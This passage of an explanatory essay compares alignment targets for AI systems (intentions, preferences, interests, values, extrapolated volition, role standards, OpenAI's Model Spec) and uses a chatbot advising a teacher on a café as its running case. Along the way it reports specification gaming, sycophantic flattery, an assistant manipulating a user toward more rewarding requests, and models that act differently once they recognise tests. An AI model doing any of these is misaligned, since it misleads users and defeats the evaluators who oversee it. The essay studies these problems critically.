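| Interests | Warns her against the plan, if losing her savings would make her life worse | What makes a life go well, and how the café would turn out |
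| Values | Follows a moral principle, such as telling the truth and leaving the decision to her | Which principles apply, and whether the chatbot followed them |

Gabriel found a problem with each of the first five. Literal obedience turned everything King Midas touched into gold, and it led an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners to circle endlessly for points without finishing the race. A person's intention may be clear but rest on a mistake, as the teacher's does. Revealed preferences cover only choices people have actually faced, and she has never opened a café. These preferences also include malicious wishes and wishes about how other people should live.

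Informed, rational people can still want to harm themselves or others, so informed preferences may still need limits. Interests are a better target, and Gabriel thought people disagree less about them than about what it is rational to want. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and an account of interests doesn't settle whose interests should give way when they conflict. He therefore favoured values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". A principle can combine several of the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, would let people direct a machine as they liked unless doing so would hurt someone else.

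The better targets are mostly harder to check. Anyone can see whether the chatbot said the café would work, but nobody can tell that evening whether the café would make the teacher's life better. An evaluator who has to judge whether an answer served the teacher's interests will probably reward one that sounds responsible. Moving from preferences to interests could therefore widen the gap between apparent and true value. Principles about the chatbot's own conduct are a partial exception, because "mention any serious flaw you find" is easier to check than "make her life go better".

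### Extrapolating what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a far more ambitious use of informed preferences, as the goal for a hypothetical machine much more intelligent than people. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

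The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The machine would act on these wishes where they agreed. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing something about.

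The extrapolation takes account of who people would like to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The machine can detect that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish, as he would about the diamond. At medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, Fred could not understand it at all.

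The teacher's case is short-distance, because she can walk down the street and count customers. Checking is much harder at medium distance, because someone who agrees after a year of argument may have learned something or been misled by a skilled persuader, and we can't tell which from their agreement. At long distance, people could only trust the procedure. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid. The hunter-gatherer could hardly confirm that the computer scientist's wish was a correct extrapolation of his own.

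Yudkowsky knew that a procedure does not extrapolate volition just because it is called that. He wrote that one could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant and reading Fred's wishes from the waving leaves. He wanted an immature machine to stop or call a programmer if the extrapolation became too chaotic. That would catch a procedure that gave no clear answer, but not one that gave a clear but wrong answer. His target leaves no room for false success in principle, because nobody's present approval counts as success, but in practice the problem recurs in the extrapolation, where people are least able to see it. The philosophical doubts about whether a fully informed self would have one settled set of wishes apply here too.

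### From preferences to the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, looked for a more modest target. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another, and that people build these rankings from their reasons and values. The teacher might rate the café and her present job separately for independence, income and time with her children, weigh these ratings against each other, and then choose. A system that observes only her choice has no information about the ratings or how she weighed them, so it may predict badly when the options change.

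Weighing options does not always settle how they compare. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure, comfortable country without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they are not equal either. A system that gives every option a single score has to rank them anyway.

The theory of rational choice behind much AI research doesn't help here, because it covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences are worth having. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that scores suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. A general assistant works on many tasks over a long period, during which its user's preferences change. If they change because the user has learned something, the assistant can follow the better-informed preferences. But if the user drifts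 into new values or deliberately adopts them, neither the old nor the new preferences are necessarily better informed.

A general assistant may also have an incentive to choose its own tasks. Suppose its reward depends on the state of the world, s, and on the current request, c, and that it maximises the total over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

Suppose a system scores 5 for checking a plan and 9 for encouraging someone, and loses 1 if it talks the teacher into asking for encouragement instead of a check. It gains 3 overall by persuading the teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests and so never compare the 5 with the 9, but they concede that it is unclear how to do this at scale.

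They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general chatbot's role is to be a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It understands that their values may matter more than their immediate request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. With the teacher, it would report the other cafés' sales and might ask how much risk she can bear, but it would not claim to know whether a risky café is better than a secure job.

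Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Evaluators usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their preferences are therefore evidence about a standard, so the usual description of RLHF as satisfying human preferences is misleading.

Calling the target good assistance describes the training more accurately, but an answer can still appear to meet the target without meeting it, because the system learns what good assistance is from evaluators' judgments. An evaluator who knows nothing about the street may give full marks to an answer that calls 300 coffees a day a realistic forecast. The new target probably reduces flattery, since "Would a good assistant say this?" leaves less room for a taste for praise than "Did you like it?", but it doesn't help an evaluator who lacks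 the facts.

### Recording why people want things

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want systems to represent people's values in more detail. They argue that a record of preferences mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts work before friends looks the same in such a record whether they are ambitious or afraid of what others think. Written principles can be read in several ways. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle "be helpful" doesn't settle whether it should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas.

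Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative they call thick models of value. These models restrict what can count as a value and record how values support or improve on one another. Edelman and colleagues compare them to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences without telling them what to say.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from earlier work led by one of them, Oliver Klingefjord. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", it asked what they would pay attention to when choosing the words. Some participants who had wanted to quote the Bible at her came to focus on whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value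 instead of another in that situation. The researchers linked these judgments into a graph to find the values that people collectively considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

That is remarkable agreement on such a divisive subject, but it measures approval of the process, not whether a chatbot guided by the graph would do the girl more good. The interviewer could also have influenced the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that when values are recorded as text, people may simply accept what a model suggests, and their satisfaction may then reflect manipulation. They also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

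A chatbot using such a model would ask the teacher why she wants a café. If she mainly wants a place where neighbours meet, it might suggest a weekend stall, which would risk far less money. This could be much more useful than an answer about coffee sales alone. But a chatbot rewarded for seeming to understand her could learn to flatter her values instead of her plan, by telling her that few people care so much about their neighbours.

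Economists and philosophers who want to keep preferences as the target have tried to repair them. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, some correct preferences for bias, and some count the preferences people want to have. A defender can add that the teacher wants a café that survives, so false reassurance goes against her own preferences. This is a good reply in her case, which needs no richer theory. Edelman and colleagues object that every repair relies on a judgment from outside the theory, for example about what counts as full information. But thick models rely on outside judgments too. One version doesn't count acquiring wealth as a value because it is only a means to other things, and someone had to make that judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help.

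### What developers now write down

AI companies already train models on written standards. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, revises them, then trains on the revisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions they should follow when these conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it.

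Several of the rules concern users' interests. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which would include keeping people talking by making them dependent on a chatbot. Under the rules, a model should be warm and polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's best interest. OpenAI also promises never to use background instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise a model's objectivity.

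Other rules protect users' freedom to decide for themselves. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. OpenAI says that if its models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it dwells on the need to justify the business ethically.

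These rules suggest that the model should tell the teacher the forecast is weak, then help her with the café if she wants to go ahead. But users can override the truthfulness default with an explicit instruction, and "Tell me this is going to work" might look like one. OpenAI requires explicit instructions to keep such changes in the open. That counts against reassuring her, because she would probably take the answer as an honest opinion. If she had written that she knew the forecast was poor and wanted a pep talk, she would have known not to take the reassurance that way.

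Edelman and colleagues class OpenAI's Model Spec with written principles that lack structure. This seems too harsh, because the Model Spec resembles the systems they exempt, such as law, which have procedures for interpretation and a body of precedent. It ranks rules by authority, lists considerations for unclear cases, and includes worked examples. OpenAI compares it to a constitution with case law, and agrees that "be honest" is not a complete guide to what to do.

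### Is it paternalistic?

A chatbot that serves the teacher's interests or deeper values may overrule her. Yudkowsky thought that people, at least, should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky did not extend this to a genie that warns Fred his wish is deadly and then grants it when he insists. He saw little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. How far a helper should defer therefore depends partly on what the helper can do and whether anyone can undo it.

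The café plan is much less dangerous than a deadly wish, and the best reply to the charge of paternalism is that informing someone is different from overriding them. If the chatbot tells the teacher about the other cafés, she still makes the decision, with more knowledge. It would take over part of that decision by refusing to help until she gives up the idea.

The distinction is less clear when an assistant chooses which facts to stress, since it could describe the same street as a place where cafés fail or as a proven market for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let an assistant dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger. A thick model may intrude in a different way, since a man who says he wants to be rich might resent a chatbot more for repeatedly asking what he really cares about than for bluntly telling him he will fail.

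### Who sets the standard?

Gabriel argued that discovering the true moral theory would not solve this problem, because people would still disagree for good reasons. A machine built on one theory would therefore impose it on people who didn't accept it. He instead looked for a fair way to choose principles and considered three approaches.

One way to choose a target is to build on what people already agree about, such as human rights. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But companies had produced the largest share of the documents, Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented, and the documents often used the same words to mean different things. Another way is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe and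 probably under human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The last way is to add up everyone's views, but individuals' preferences are often inconsistent, and every method of adding them up has serious problems.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against simply counting evaluators' votes. If most evaluators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority verdict will probably repeat them. It may be better to choose evaluators from the people most affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

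If negotiations fail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting different groups run their own systems where these hardly affect anyone else. The second suggestion could allow flattery. A chatbot that praises its user's business plans may do little harm to other people, so a company could offer it to anyone who wanted one. The target would then again be the user's preference for praise. A minimum standard for all assistants could prevent this, but only if the people negotiating it agreed to limit what users may choose.

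Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and the company collects public feedback, but a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. This process is far from a negotiation among everyone affected. In its defence, OpenAI says that publishing the rules lets outsiders see what it intends, tell a fault from a deliberate choice, and argue for changes. Users can do these things more easily with a written rule than with a reward model whose standards nobody outside the company has seen.

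### Who can tell whether a system complies?

OpenAI measures its models' compliance with the Model Spec by testing them on scenarios meant to cover as many of its rules as possible, and reports the overall compliance rates.

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

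OpenAI takes the results as evidence of real and broad improvement, though it attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by newer rules. Some failures are expected, because the company writes rules up to about three months ahead of how its models behave. The overall rates cover everything from style to safety, so they don't show how often a model flatters people or encourages dependence.

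The rates also depend on a grader's judgment. The documentation in *model spec evals* shows a sample run with 587 test cases and scores labelled "model-graded". The run tested GPT-4o mini and used GPT-5, apparently as the grader. A grader from the same company may share some of the tested model's blind spots. Like a human evaluator, it may also lack relevant facts. If the teacher's chatbot replied that the plan was promising but carried some risks, a grader without information about the other cafés could well mark the answer as honest and balanced.

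OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has tested a given rule. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex covers how the model avoids destroying data but does not clearly test whether it pauses for approval when it should.

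The best answer to this objection is to write standards that someone can check against known facts. A tester can plant a false sales forecast in a business plan and see whether the model mentions it, however reassuring its answer sounds. For that rule, apparent and real compliance are nearly the same. The test doesn't show whether the model served the teacher's interests, which would require following what happened to her and her savings. Planted flaws may also become less informative, because GovAI expects models that are better at recognising tests to be harder to test. It suggests also monitoring models after release, when the business plans are real and nobody has marked the mistakes in advance.
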